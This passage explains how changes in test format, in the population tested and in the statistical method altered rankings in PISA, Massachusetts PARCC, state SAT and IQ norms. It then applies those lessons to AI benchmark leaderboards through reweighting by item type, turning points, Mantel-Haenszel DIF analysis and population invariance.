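An item's computer shift is positive if the item is harder on screen, negative if it is easier, and zero if its difficulty is the same. Items with no detectable shift link the computer scores to earlier paper scores. The adjustment uses the same shift for an item in every country, so it can remove the average effect of computers and their effect on particular questions. It cannot correct for computers hurting one country's pupils more than another's.

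### How much of the PISA order survived

After this adjustment, the ranking of countries looked stable. The correlation between their average science scores on paper and on computer was 0.98. A random split of the schools into two halves gave a correlation of only 0.93, so the OECD concluded that sampling alone could explain the differences between paper and computer.

That comparison slightly understates the effect of the switch. The paper and computer groups came from the same schools, whereas the two halves came from different schools, so the halves would have agreed less even if every pupil had used paper. A correlation of 0.98 also allows many small changes in rank. If countries' averages follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.87, so about 6% of the pairs of countries change order. Most of those pairs would already have had very similar scores.

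The OECD also looked for computer effects in each of 57 national samples. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found two significant effects in mathematics, one in reading and three in science. The OECD acknowledges that the samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects, so the remaining countries may have had such effects too.

In Germany, Ireland and Sweden, pupils who used computers scored lower than those who used paper in all three subjects, before any adjustment. In reading, the gap was similar in each country, between 0.15 and 0.20 standard deviations (0.2 is roughly 20 PISA points), so it lowered the averages but hardly affected the order of the three. In science, the gap was 0.25 standard deviations in Germany and only 0.07 in Sweden. The difference is about 18 points, enough to reorder two countries with similar scores.

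When the analysis kept only items that supposedly worked equally well in both versions, the loss in science was still about 0.2 in Germany, compared with 0.03 in Sweden. Chance could explain part of this difference. About 800 pupils in each of these countries took science items, so the standard error of the difference between two countries' losses is very roughly 0.1. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the effect of using a computer differed between countries.

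The questions kept almost the same order of difficulty. Across all countries, the correlation between a question's difficulty on paper and on computer was 0.94. This is good evidence that both versions tested much the same knowledge, but it does not show that countries or pupils kept their ranks. If every question became harder by the same amount for German pupils alone, the order of difficulty would stay the same, but Germany would fall in the rankings.

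### Some districts on paper, others online

The switch to computers also affected comparisons in Massachusetts, because in 2015 and 2016 the state let each district choose whether its pupils took the PARCC exam on paper or online. About half went online.

Backes and Cowan (2019), in *Is the pen mightier than the keyboard?*, compared similar pupils who took the paper and online versions of a test. The online pupils scored 0.10 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.25 lower in English. In FutureEd's interview *Paper vs. Online Testing*, Backes said these gaps amounted to as much as 5.4 months of learning in mathematics and 11 months in English.

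The districts that switched to online tests had been the stronger ones, and their scores fell towards those of weaker districts that had kept paper. Suppose one district leads another by 0.15 standard deviations in English when both use paper. If only the leader moves online and its average score falls by 0.25, it trails by 0.10, although its pupils know as much English as before. Leaderboards that compare models run with different scaffolds have the same problem.

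In English, the switch to online testing lowered scores most for pupils who were already weak readers, pupils with limited English and those in special education. Testing every pupil online would therefore widen the gap between strong and weak readers, even though the online test narrowed the gap between districts that used different versions.

Some of the penalty probably came from unfamiliarity with online testing. Education Week (2018) reported that the penalty shrank by half in English and by a third in mathematics after schools had a year of experience with the online format. Backes also suggests that the screen made some items harder, since pupils had to scroll between a passage and its questions instead of flipping pages in a booklet.

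The Fordham Institute's *How does phasing out paper-and-pencil tests affect student performance?* reports that Massachusetts began adjusting scores for the difference in 2017. When the state later moved to another online test, the effect was very small. Paper and online scores also predicted pupils' later grades about equally well. The large penalty in 2015 was therefore specific to one exam at one time, and a test developer cannot assume that the next switch will have the same effect or no effect.

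### Paying pupils to try

PISA results do not affect a pupil's grades, so some pupils may not try very hard. If pupils in one country try less than those in another, the ranking partly measures effort.

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave pupils in two American and four Shanghai high schools a short mathematics test made of old PISA questions. Just before the test, some American pupils received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai received a similar offer in Chinese currency. They had no time to study after hearing about the money, so it could only change how hard they tried during the test.

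The American pupils' scores rose substantially but the Shanghai pupils' did not, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. The Shanghai result suggests that pupils there had already been trying hard.

In the 2012 PISA mathematics test, Shanghai came first and the United States 36th, according to THE Journal's *Motivation a Major Factor in U.S. Student Test Performance* (2017). Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the extra effort they measured would move the United States to about 19th. That rise of 17 places corresponds to only a little over 20 PISA points, because many countries in the middle of the table had similar scores.

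The estimate assumes that pupils at two high schools represent the whole country, and that the American score would rise while every other country's stayed the same. The experiment tested neither assumption. Pupils in France or Sweden might also have tried harder for money, which would cancel some of the American gain. The experiment is good evidence that effort changed the gap between these American and Chinese schools.

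The incentives in India had no such effect, but the results are compatible because money can only raise a score if pupils know how to solve problems they would otherwise skip or rush.

### Coached for one test, given another

American school districts in the 1980s were under strong pressure to raise their scores on standardised tests, and many used the same test year after year. Teachers learned which topics the test covered and what form its questions took. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) investigated whether rising scores meant that pupils knew more.

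Koretz and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, high-poverty urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another in 1987. The district's average mathematics score immediately dropped by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers and pupils got used to the new test. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes that had not prepared for it. The pupils scored about half a school year lower than their results on the new test implied.

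Both tests covered third-grade mathematics, so much of what the pupils had gained seems to have been specific to one test. Low effort might explain poor results on a researcher's test that does not count, but it cannot explain the drop in 1987, when the unfamiliar test was the official one. Education Week described wide gaps between the district scores and the researchers' results in *Question & Answer* (1991), an interview with Koretz.

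Other figures from the period fit this account. The scores that states and districts reported rose faster than results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test whose questions stay secret. (Outdated norms, which the next section discusses, also made many districts look better than they were.)

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the idea that high stakes inflate scores, arguing that the evidence for it is thin. It points out that Koretz and colleagues named neither the district nor the tests, so their study is hard to check or repeat. They also studied only one district, which may have been unusual.

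The study covered only one district, so it also provides no direct evidence about the order of districts. Coaching would have distorted the ranking only if some districts coached more than others, much as unequal practice at a benchmark's task distorts rankings of AI models. That seems likely, and giving several districts the same unfamiliar test would have shown whether the ranking was distorted.

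### Where people and models differ as test-takers

People tire, lose interest and remember earlier questions, so a researcher who tests the same pupil twice cannot easily separate the effect of a new format from that of having already sat a test. That is why the PISA field trial gave the two versions to different pupils. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a model by giving it the same item in both formats, each in a fresh conversation, and can repeat this as often as the budget allows. Differences in how a format change affects each model are therefore much easier to measure than differences in how it affects each country.

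However, a model may have memorised the original items during training. If so, repeating the tests cannot show how much of a change in its score comes from the new format and how much comes from memorised answers no longer helping.

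## What happened to rankings of people when the population tested changed?

Rankings of American states by SAT results changed drastically when researchers adjusted for how many pupils had taken the test, because in some states only a few strong pupils took it. Narrow or outdated norm samples changed rankings less, since they tended to raise or lower everyone's results together. In PISA, most countries rank about the same whichever statistical method analysts use, but some in the middle of the table move five places or more.

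### States ranked by SAT score

The SAT is an admissions test for American colleges, and in the 1980s pupils chose whether to take it. In 1984, Iowa had the highest average score, 1,089, and South Carolina had the lowest, 803. But only 3% of Iowa's graduates took the test, compared with 49% of South Carolina's, Education Week reported at the time.

Many Midwestern colleges preferred the ACT to the SAT, so the few pupils in Iowa who took the SAT were mostly applying to selective colleges elsewhere. In South Carolina, many average pupils also took the SAT. As more of a state's pupils take an admissions test, the average score falls because the added pupils tend to be weaker than those already taking it.

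A rough calculation suggests that differences in who took the test could explain most of Iowa's 286-point lead over South Carolina. Suppose two states have identical pupils, whose scores would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points if everyone took the test. If only the strongest 3% take it in one state and the strongest 49% in the other, the averages will differ by about 290 points. Test-takers are not exactly the strongest pupils, but even if ability had a correlation of only 0.7 with the tendency to take the test, the gap would be about 200 points. This doesn't prove that the two states' pupils were equally able.

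In 1984, the sociologists Brian Powell and Lala Carr Steelman adjusted the state averages for participation. This kind of adjustment predicts each state's average from the share of pupils who took the test, then ranks the states by how far they scored above or below the prediction. Powell and Steelman also examined income, race, sex and school characteristics. According to *Decline in ACT Mean Scores* (Mouw, Cody and Canivez, 1986), participation appeared to account for 82% of the differences among states.

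If participation explains 82% of the variation in the states' averages, the correlation between the original and adjusted averages is 0.42 (the square root of 1 − 0.82). If the averages follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.28, so adjusting for participation would change the order of roughly 440 of the 1,225 pairs of states.

### Why adjusting the averages is not enough

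The share of pupils who took a test does not reveal which pupils they were. More recent SAT results from the University of Kansas illustrate the difficulty:

| State | Share of pupils tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2% | 1,239 |
| Wisconsin | 2% | 1,236 |
| Vermont | 45% | 1,099 |
| Pennsylvania | 48% | 1,078 |
| Ohio | 18% | 1,044 |
| Texas | 71% | 978 |
| Rhode Island | 95% | 958 |
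| Oklahoma | 18% | 953 |
| West Virginia | 90% | 923 |

Ohio and Oklahoma tested the same share of pupils, so adjusting for participation would leave their 91-point gap unchanged. If Ohio's test-takers were mostly volunteers and Oklahoma's mostly came from schools that tested everyone, much of the gap would still come from differences in who took the test. Rhode Island and West Virginia are easier to compare because nearly all of their pupils took it.

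The adjustment can also remove real differences. If states with weaker schools happen to have higher participation, the prediction will attribute their low scores to participation and make their schools look better than they are. Wainer, Holland and colleagues (1985) concluded in *On "State Education Statistics"* that statistical adjustment could not sufficiently remove the bias from pupils choosing whether to take the test.

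Selection can also distort comparisons over time. In Illinois, the share of pupils taking the ACT rose from about 58% in 1971 to 72% in 1983, and the average score fell from 20.4 to 18.8. Mouw and colleagues adjusted a sample of 16,693 results for sex, race, income and school size, and report that changes in these characteristics accounted for more than half of the decline. But they measured the decline in squared units, which makes the share look larger. In ordinary points, the adjustment reduced the fall by about a third, from 1.6 to 1.1.

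### The wall chart

The College Board, which owns the SAT, began publishing state averages in 1982 and warned that comparing states on SAT scores alone was invalid, Education Week reported. In 1984, US Secretary of Education Terrel Bell published a large table of state education statistics, which became known as the wall chart. It compared states by average SAT or ACT scores, among other measures.

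Critics objected immediately. Education Week reported that Archie Lapointe, who directed the National Assessment of Educational Progress, called using admissions tests for this purpose "clearly inappropriate". The Congressional Research Service (1984) warned that participation varied so much that comparing states could be deceptive. According to another Education Week article, the SAT and ACT were hard to compare with each other and gave little information about what pupils had learned in school.

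The department kept the chart despite the criticism. Years later, the chair of the committee that wrote the first professional standards for tests in 1954 was still calling the chart "totally misleading" in a talk published by the National Academies.

### Norms from a narrow group

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale in 1916. He set its norms using about 1,000 children, mostly from California. None was born abroad, and few had ancestors from outside western Europe.

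Terman set the scale so that the average child in this sample would have an IQ of about 100, so an IQ of 90 meant scoring below the average for these children. A child of recent immigrants in New York could be average for the city and still score 90. The 1937 revision used more than 3,000 children from 11 states, but all of them were white.

A narrow norm sample like this gives a wrong impression of how a child compares with the whole country, but it rarely changes which of two children ranks higher. When two ten-year-olds take the same items, the same conversion turns their answers into IQs, so the one with more correct answers stays ahead. The order can change between children of different ages. If the ten-year-olds in the norm sample were unusually able and the eight-year-olds were not, every ten-year-old tested later would lose points relative to every eight-year-old.

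### Norms that grow old

In 1984, the political scientist James Flynn showed that norms also go out of date. He collected 73 studies in which the same people took two versions of the Stanford-Binet or the Wechsler intelligence tests. They generally scored higher on the version with older norms, because the earlier norm samples had done less well. Flynn estimated that average performance in the United States had risen by 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year.

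Psychologists disagree about whether this rise, now called the Flynn effect, means that people became more intelligent, but it inflates scores on old norms either way. If two children both take a test with norms set 25 years ago, each gains about 7.5 points and their order stays the same. But suppose one child scores 104 on those norms and another scores 100 on new ones. On the new norms, the first child would score about 96 or 97, below the second. Mixing norms of different ages can therefore change how people rank.

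### Every state above average

In the 1980s, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, and his group, Friends for Education, reported that all 32 states that gave commercial achievement tests to their elementary pupils statewide scored above the national norm. So did about 90% of school districts. Yet many of the 32 states were below the national average on other measures, such as graduation rates.

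The norm came from a sample of pupils who had taken the test in an earlier year, so most states could score above it if achievement had risen since then. A 1990 study by Robert Linn and colleagues largely confirmed Cannell's pattern and found that old norms explained part of it.

Other explanations include coaching, for which Koretz and colleagues found evidence in one district, and excluding weak pupils from testing. Cannell suspected that some teachers were cheating. *Source of Lake Wobegon* also blames poor test security. These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably varied by state.

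The possible causes of inflated scores affect the order of states differently. If every state had used one test with one set of old norms, all the scores would have been too high, but the ranking could still have been correct. However, states chose among at least six commercial tests, whose norms could differ in age and quality. Coaching, exclusions and cheating can also raise one state's scores more than another's. Cannell's finding showed that the states' absolute standing was unreliable, but it did not show whether their order was wrong.

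### Which countries take part in PISA

A country can also fall in the rankings because more countries take part. Between 2006 and 2009, England's PISA reading score fell by one point, from 496 to 495, but its rank dropped from 17th of 57 to 25th of 65. The UK government (2010) noted that two newcomers, Shanghai and Singapore, had scored well above England and that several existing participants had improved.

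Differences in which countries took part also account for at least part of the disagreement between international tests. Smithers's *Confusion in the Ranks* compares England's joint 27th place of 65 in PISA 2009 mathematics with its tenth place of 42 in TIMSS 2011. Twenty countries scored significantly above England in PISA. Five of them also did so in TIMSS, and 11 did not take part in TIMSS. Only the remaining four took part in TIMSS and did not score significantly above England.

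### The dispute over PISA's reading items

PISA gives different pupils different sets of questions, called booklets, so it needs a statistical model to put their results on one scale. Until 2012, it used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. This model assumes that a question has the same difficulty in every country.

Two Danish statisticians, Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen, tested that assumption on the 2006 reading data and found strong evidence against it in the form of differential item functioning (DIF) between countries. Kreiner said that no item worked the same way in all 56 countries.

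They then ranked the countries using different groups of items. The results, from a paper first released in 2013 and published in a journal the following year, appear in Stewart (2013), in *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?*:

| Country | Highest possible rank | Lowest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 25 |
| Denmark | 5 | 37 |
| Japan | 8 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 30 |

Kreiner concluded that the PISA rankings were useless. Ray Adams, a technical adviser to the OECD, had argued in reply to an earlier version of the work that Kreiner had picked small groups of items that showed the most variation, and that the differences would even out over a large pool. Kreiner later used PISA's own groupings and left out eight items that PISA had dropped in some countries, but still found large changes in rank.

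Andreas Schleicher of the OECD gave a fuller reply, which ScienceGuide's *Rankings en verschillen* (2013) reprints. He pointed out that Kreiner and Christensen had used only one of 13 booklets, and as few as 250 pupils in some countries, whereas PISA tested at least 4,000 in each country. Small samples do make ranks less stable, but Kreiner and Christensen had also simulated how much ranks should vary by chance under the Rasch model, so Schleicher's point about sample size does not fully answer their evidence.

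Schleicher also argued that items should work differently across countries. If one country teaches more algebra than another, its pupils should do relatively better on algebra. A test without such differences could include only what every school teaches in the same way. On this view, DIF can reflect a real difference in what pupils know, and a fair ranking needs a good mix of items but doesn't need each item to work the same way in every country.

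This makes the number and choice of items central. Robitzsch (2022), in *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, gives a formula for the uncertainty that DIF adds to a country's average:

*error from the choice of items = s / √I*

Here *s* is the typical size of the differences between items for a country, and *I* is the number of items. His results for the 70 mathematics items of PISA 2018 imply an error of about 1.8 points, which testing more pupils would not reduce. With the same *s*, the error would be 2.8 points for 28 items, the number in the 2006 reading test, and 4 points for 14 items.

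In the middle of the table, a few points can move a country several places. In the OECD's *Range of rank on the PISA 2006 science scale*, nine countries and economies, from Slovenia (519) to Ireland (508), scored within 11 points of each other. Adams was therefore right that Kreiner's small groups of items exaggerated the instability of the full test. But the full reading test had only 28 items, too few to eliminate the instability. PISA's designers had also ranked the countries in the 2006 test using only the items that each country considered most important, and the order changed little.

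### Country order under other statistical models

Later researchers kept the full data and changed the analysis. John Jerrim first reproduced the 2015 PISA scores and then varied the method. He gave some questions more weight, ignored questions that pupils had not reached, and altered the difficulty of questions. He reports in FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) that most correlations between the old and new country results were around 0.99. If the country averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 means that about one pair of countries in 22 changes order.

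*Accounting for Measurement Bias* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines DIF in PISA 2022. Pupils' answers alone cannot show which items are unfair. If Finnish pupils did relatively badly on half of the reading items, analysts could decide that those items were unfair to Finland and raise its score, or that the other half were unusually easy for Finnish pupils and lower it.

PISA first assumes that every item works the same way in every country. It then flags items whose results in a country differ too much from the model's predictions, and gives them a separate difficulty in that country. Ouyang and colleagues instead looked for the solution with the smallest total differences between countries in how the items work. They compared the resulting ranking of 37 countries with one from a stricter version of PISA's method.

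| Subject | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order, of 666 | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.964 | 12 | Almost all moves were between neighbours |
| Science | 0.945 | 18 | United Kingdom 12th or 17th |
| Reading | 0.883 | 39 | Finland 14th or 22nd |

The top five countries in mathematics and science were the same under both methods. Reading varied most, probably because translation and culture affect reading questions more. It is unclear which method places Finland correctly. The new method was more accurate in most simulations, but other methods could be more accurate when differential item functioning (DIF) affected many items, and reading had the most DIF.

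Robitzsch varied more of the analysis at once, calculating the mathematics averages of 45 countries in PISA 2018 in 162 ways. These combined different statistical models, treatments of differential item functioning (DIF) and unanswered questions, sets of items, and parts of the test session. Austria's average ranged from 503.6 to 514.8. Across countries, the choice of method added around 3 points of uncertainty, about as much as the sampling of pupils.

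The use of the Rasch model, which was Kreiner's main criticism, mattered least. Choosing between it and two more flexible models typically shifted a country's average by 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the treatment of differential item functioning (DIF) and 1.8 for which part of the test session was counted. Pupils' performance seems to decline more in some countries than in others as a test goes on.

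These studies support Kreiner's claim that DIF is widespread, but not his conclusion that the rankings are useless. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* found some DIF in all 19 of the PISA 2018 science items it examined, across ten countries and economies. Yet most pairs of countries keep their order when analysts handle DIF differently. PISA is reliable enough to rank Japan against Mexico in mathematics, but not to rank Finland against countries with similar reading scores.

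### What testing bodies changed

The most effective response to the SAT problem was to stop relying on volunteers. *On State Education Statistics* (1984), by researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, proposed expanding the National Assessment to give accurate results for each state. The National Assessment held trial state assessments in 1990 and 1992, using samples chosen to represent each state's public-school pupils. This removed the advantage a state gained by testing only its college applicants. States still differ in poverty and other circumstances, so *Exploring Statistical Adjustment of Results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Williams, 1999) adjusted the trial results for pupils' backgrounds.

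Some states now give the SAT to all 11th-grade pupils, according to the College Board's *2025 South Dakota SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025). This makes those states easier to compare with one another but much harder to compare with states where few pupils take the test.

PISA also has rules about participation. The OECD acknowledged that the United Kingdom's results for 2000 were invalid because too few schools had taken part. Stewart reports that England's education secretary, Michael Gove, still used them as evidence of decline, and that the UK Statistics Authority reprimanded him.

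Publishers of intelligence and achievement tests update their norms from time to time. The 1972 norms for the Stanford-Binet, for example, included Black and Hispanic children. In Flynn's comparisons, the same people scored lower on new norms than on old ones, which is good evidence that new norms correct inflated scores. But when a school switches to new norms, its scores drop, which can look like a decline in learning and puts it at a disadvantage against schools that have not yet switched.

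Test developers also began checking items for bias. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) recounts that older American admissions tests included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas. Developers now compare how different groups perform on each item and drop items that fail set criteria. The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that national experts review PISA items and analysts check whether each one works similarly across countries and languages. PISA tightened its threshold for flagging an item from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, on a scale where 0 means the item fits the model perfectly.

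It is less certain that this improved the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues found in simulations that PISA's flagging method often failed to identify the right items, and they criticise the OECD for not explaining its thresholds. The statistician Harvey Goldstein warned that removing items can hide important differences between countries. Robitzsch objects that an item given its own difficulty in one country no longer helps to compare that country with the rest, so countries are compared on partly different sets of items. He would remove an item only if experts find a reason to think it unfair.

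The OECD also publishes a range of ranks for each country. For science in 2006, Finland's range was 1 to 1 and Germany's was 10 to 19. The ranges help readers avoid treating every difference in rank as real. But according to TES's *Pisa rankings are 'utterly wrong'*, they did not appear in PISA's main tables in 2013, and England had no range of its own. NFER's *PISA* (2013), a commentary from an English research foundation, recommended reading the results as broad categories instead of exact ranks.

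The published ranges account for uncertainty from the sampling of pupils but not from the choice of statistical method. Robitzsch estimates that including both would make the margin of error around a typical country's average about 50% larger.

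## How can one check that a test sample represents the intended use?

A benchmark's items may not represent the questions that its readers need answered, just as the few strong pupils who took the SAT in Iowa did not represent the state. The usual check is to sort the items into types, score every model on each type, and recalculate the ranking, weighting each type by its share of the intended use. On several AI leaderboards, models with clear leads kept them after this reweighting, but models with narrow leads often lost them. The check covers only recorded traits, so it can show that a ranking is fragile but cannot prove that it is safe to use.

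### A procedure in six steps

Suppose a city benefits office wants a model to answer letters from residents. It finds a benchmark of 1,000 questions about benefits on which Model A beats Model B. To see whether the ranking applies to its letters, the office can take these steps:

1. State the target use, including who asks the questions and under what conditions the model will answer. Here it is the letters that residents send in a normal year, answered without a calculator.
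2. List the traits of a question that could help one model more than another. The office suspects that some models are good at finding the right rule but bad at working out an amount.
3. Compare the shares. In the benchmark, 80% of the questions ask about a rule and 20% ask for an amount. In the letters, 30% ask about a rule and 70% ask for an amount.
4. Score each model separately on each type of question.
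5. Multiply each of these scores by that type's share of the letters, and add up the results.
6. See whether the order of the models has changed.

| | Rule questions | Amount questions | Benchmark's mix (80% rules) | Office's mix (30% rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 76% | 78.5% |

Model A leads by 8 points on the benchmark, but Model B should lead by 9.5 points on the office's letters. Survey researchers call this kind of reweighting post-stratification.

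The second step needs the most judgement, because the trait that separates the models may not be topic, the obvious one to list. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) investigated why models tended to fail the same prompts. On ANLI, a benchmark that asks whether one statement follows from another, similar wording did not explain the shared failures, but the explanations that people had written for the errors did. Some of those explanations pointed to weak arithmetic. Reading a model's wrong answers may therefore suggest better traits than a list of subjects would.

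Sometimes researchers know the target mix exactly. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on benchmark prompts rewritten in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed a check that they still matched the original. The failure rate varied with question difficulty, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each level the same share it had in the original benchmark. They measured difficulty by the average score of all the models, so that one model's weakness could not make a question look hard.

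Reweighting makes the result less precise because it then depends heavily on the items that were scarce in the sample. In the office's mix, 200 amount questions carry 70% of the weight. By Wang's 2025 rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of the gap between the models rises from about 1.3 points to 2.3. Model B's lead is still large enough to distinguish from noise, but a 4-point lead would not be. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a statistics paper, describes a compromise in which analysts shrink all the weights towards 1, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

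### The turning point

The office may not know its own mix very well. It may have counted only a few dozen letters, or a new benefit may change what people ask. In that case it helps to know the share of rule questions at which the order turns. If that share is *w*, then:

*Model A's lead = 15w − 20(1 − w) = 35w − 20*

The lead is zero when *w* is 20/35, or 57%. Model A is ahead if rule questions make up more than 57% of the letters, and Model B is ahead if they make up less.

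If two managers disagree about whether the share is 20% or 45%, they don't need to settle it, because Model B leads in both cases. If their estimates were 50% and 65%, the choice would depend on who was right, but neither model would lead by as much as 3 points, so the office could reasonably choose on price. A tax office that mostly gets questions about rules could use the same figure to pick Model A without rerunning the benchmark.

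The turning point also has a sampling error. With 800 rule questions and 200 amount questions, chance could explain the gap between the models at any share between about 47% and 65%. If one model leads on both types, it leads on every mix of them, so there is no turning point.

With more than two types, many mixes could reverse a ranking. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes reporting the smallest change of mix that would do it. The calculation moves weight from the types on which the leader does best to those on which the rival does best, until the lead disappears. Huang calls the result the sign-flip radius. It counts both the weight removed and the weight added, so a radius of 0.25 means moving 12.5 percentage points of weight. For the benefits office, the move from 80% to 57% gives a radius of 0.46. The radius does not show how likely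 such a change is, so readers still have to judge whether their use differs from the benchmark by that much.

### Reweighted leaderboards

Huang applied the procedure to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come unevenly from 12 software projects. When every project counted equally, scores changed by as much as 12 points and a different submission ranked first. Two submissions had originally tied for first at 79.2%. The new leader, the agent TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 78.0%, while one of the former leaders fell to 76.8%.

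The new order is no more certain than the old one, because the confidence intervals of those two submissions each span about 15 points. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten and found only six in which the lead exceeded both sampling error and 2 percentage points. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, none of the gaps was distinguishable from zero. Equal weights are also arbitrary, since few companies divide their maintenance work equally among 12 projects.

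Reweighting barely changed other rankings. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, weighted occupations by the number of people employed, by average wage and by the product of the two. Its 15 models kept the same order under all three weightings. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the subjects of MMLU in three ways, one of which doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. This changed the scores but not the ranking. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks for agents, replaced its own weights for three groups of tasks with an equal weight for every task. Kimi K3 stayed first, but two models dropped out of the top ten and models in the middle changed places.

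These results are compatible, because reweighting can reverse the ranking of two models only if each leads on some type of item. A model that is better at nearly everything stays ahead under most weights. Doubling the weight of some subjects is also a smaller change than the one at the benefits office, where the share of rule questions fell from 80% to 30%.

Larger changes of subject have larger effects on rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* sorted the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and tested 15 open-weight models. 29.5% of the model pairs ranked in a different order on science items than on "art and sports" items. This comparison replaces one subject entirely with another, so most real changes in the mix of subjects should reverse fewer pairs.

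The researchers also assembled a test for a legal chatbot, and the top two models swapped places compared with a general test with balanced subjects. But the legal test also required reasoning and long answers, so the change of subject may not fully explain the swap. A similar test for a guide to traditional Korean art left the top two unchanged.

### Differential item functioning, item by item

Sorting items by hand can miss a type that matters. Researchers can use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to look for items that favour one group of test-takers, without knowing in advance what those items have in common. They match test-takers on overall ability, then compare the groups on one item at a time.

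The usual method, named after the statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, divides test-takers into bands of similar ability. For each item, it counts the right and wrong answers of both groups within each band. Suppose these are the counts for one item, with 20 models from each family in each band:

| Ability band | Family 1 right | Family 1 wrong | Family 2 right | Family 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
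| Lower | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Upper | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

*odds ratio = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)*

*a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the first family in a band, *c* and *d* are the same counts for the second family, and *n* is the number of models in the band. The top of the fraction is 12 × 12/40 + 18 × 5/40 = 5.85, and the bottom is 8 × 8/40 + 2 × 15/40 = 2.35. The odds of a right answer are therefore about 5.85/2.35 ≈ 2.5 times as high for Family 1 as for equally able models from Family 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Without the bands, almost every item would seem to favour a family with stronger models.

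If the flagged items share a trait, such as a table of figures, the evaluator should add that trait to the list in step 2, because how common it is in the target use could determine which family leads.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this analysis on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using results from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched the models on overall score, 13 of the 398 items favoured one developer's models. When they matched the models separately for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, only one item still did.

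A likely explanation is that models with equal overall scores performed differently on particular kinds of request. Whether a model can reproduce a song's lyrics depends largely on what it memorised in training, and scores on the copyright items were less closely related to scores on the other two kinds of item than those two sets of scores were to each other. A buyer who cares about dangerous requests could therefore give the copyright items little or no weight. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores may also have absorbed real differences between the developers, so the missing flags do not prove that the developers are alike.

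The number of independent models is a more basic problem. Twenty-one models from one company share much of their training, so they are not 21 independent data points. A quirk of that training could appear in all of them and look like a well-replicated finding. Zheng and Yang, who studied open models, could keep one model for each combination of owner and family and still have at least 204 per benchmark. Nobody can get a sample that large from the leading commercial models, because only a few companies make them.

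DIF analysis can also compare versions of an item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked whether items were as difficult in other languages as in English, after adjusting for the models' overall ability in each language. On average, 48% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% of items in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%. These differences need not change the order of the models, but an evaluator whose users write in Swahili needs results in Swahili, and giving more weight to English items on the right topics is not a substitute.

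### Population invariance

Test publishers often convert scores on one test into scores on another, for example when they replace an old exam. The benefits office does something similar if it uses benchmark scores to predict how models will do on its letters. The simplest conversion places a model as many standard deviations from the average on the second test as on the first:

*predicted score = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X)*

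Here *x* is the model's score on the benchmark X, Y is the test made of real letters, and SD is the standard deviation. If one such line fits every group of models, which psychometricians call population invariance, a higher benchmark score predicts a higher score on the letters. If the groups need different lines, a model can score lower than another on the benchmark and still be the better choice.

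In 2000, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland of the Educational Testing Service proposed a measure of how far the groups' conversions differ. At a benchmark score of *x*, it is:

*RMSD(x) = √( Σ wⱼ × [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) / SD of Y*

In this formula, *e(x)* is the converted score when all test-takers share one line, *eⱼ(x)* is the converted score from group *j*'s own line, and *wⱼ* is that group's share of the test-takers. The formula gives the root-mean-square difference, which is zero when every group has the same conversion at score *x*. Averaging the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root gives one figure for the whole test.

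Suppose that 70% on the benchmark converts to 60% on the letters for all models together, but to 63% for open-weight models and 57% for commercial ones. If each group makes up half of the sample and the standard deviation on the letters is 15 points, the measure is 3/15, or 0.2. If one point on the benchmark corresponds to one point on the letters, a commercial model that scored 72% on the benchmark would be expected to score about 59% on the letters, which is lower than the 63% expected of an open-weight model that scored 70%.

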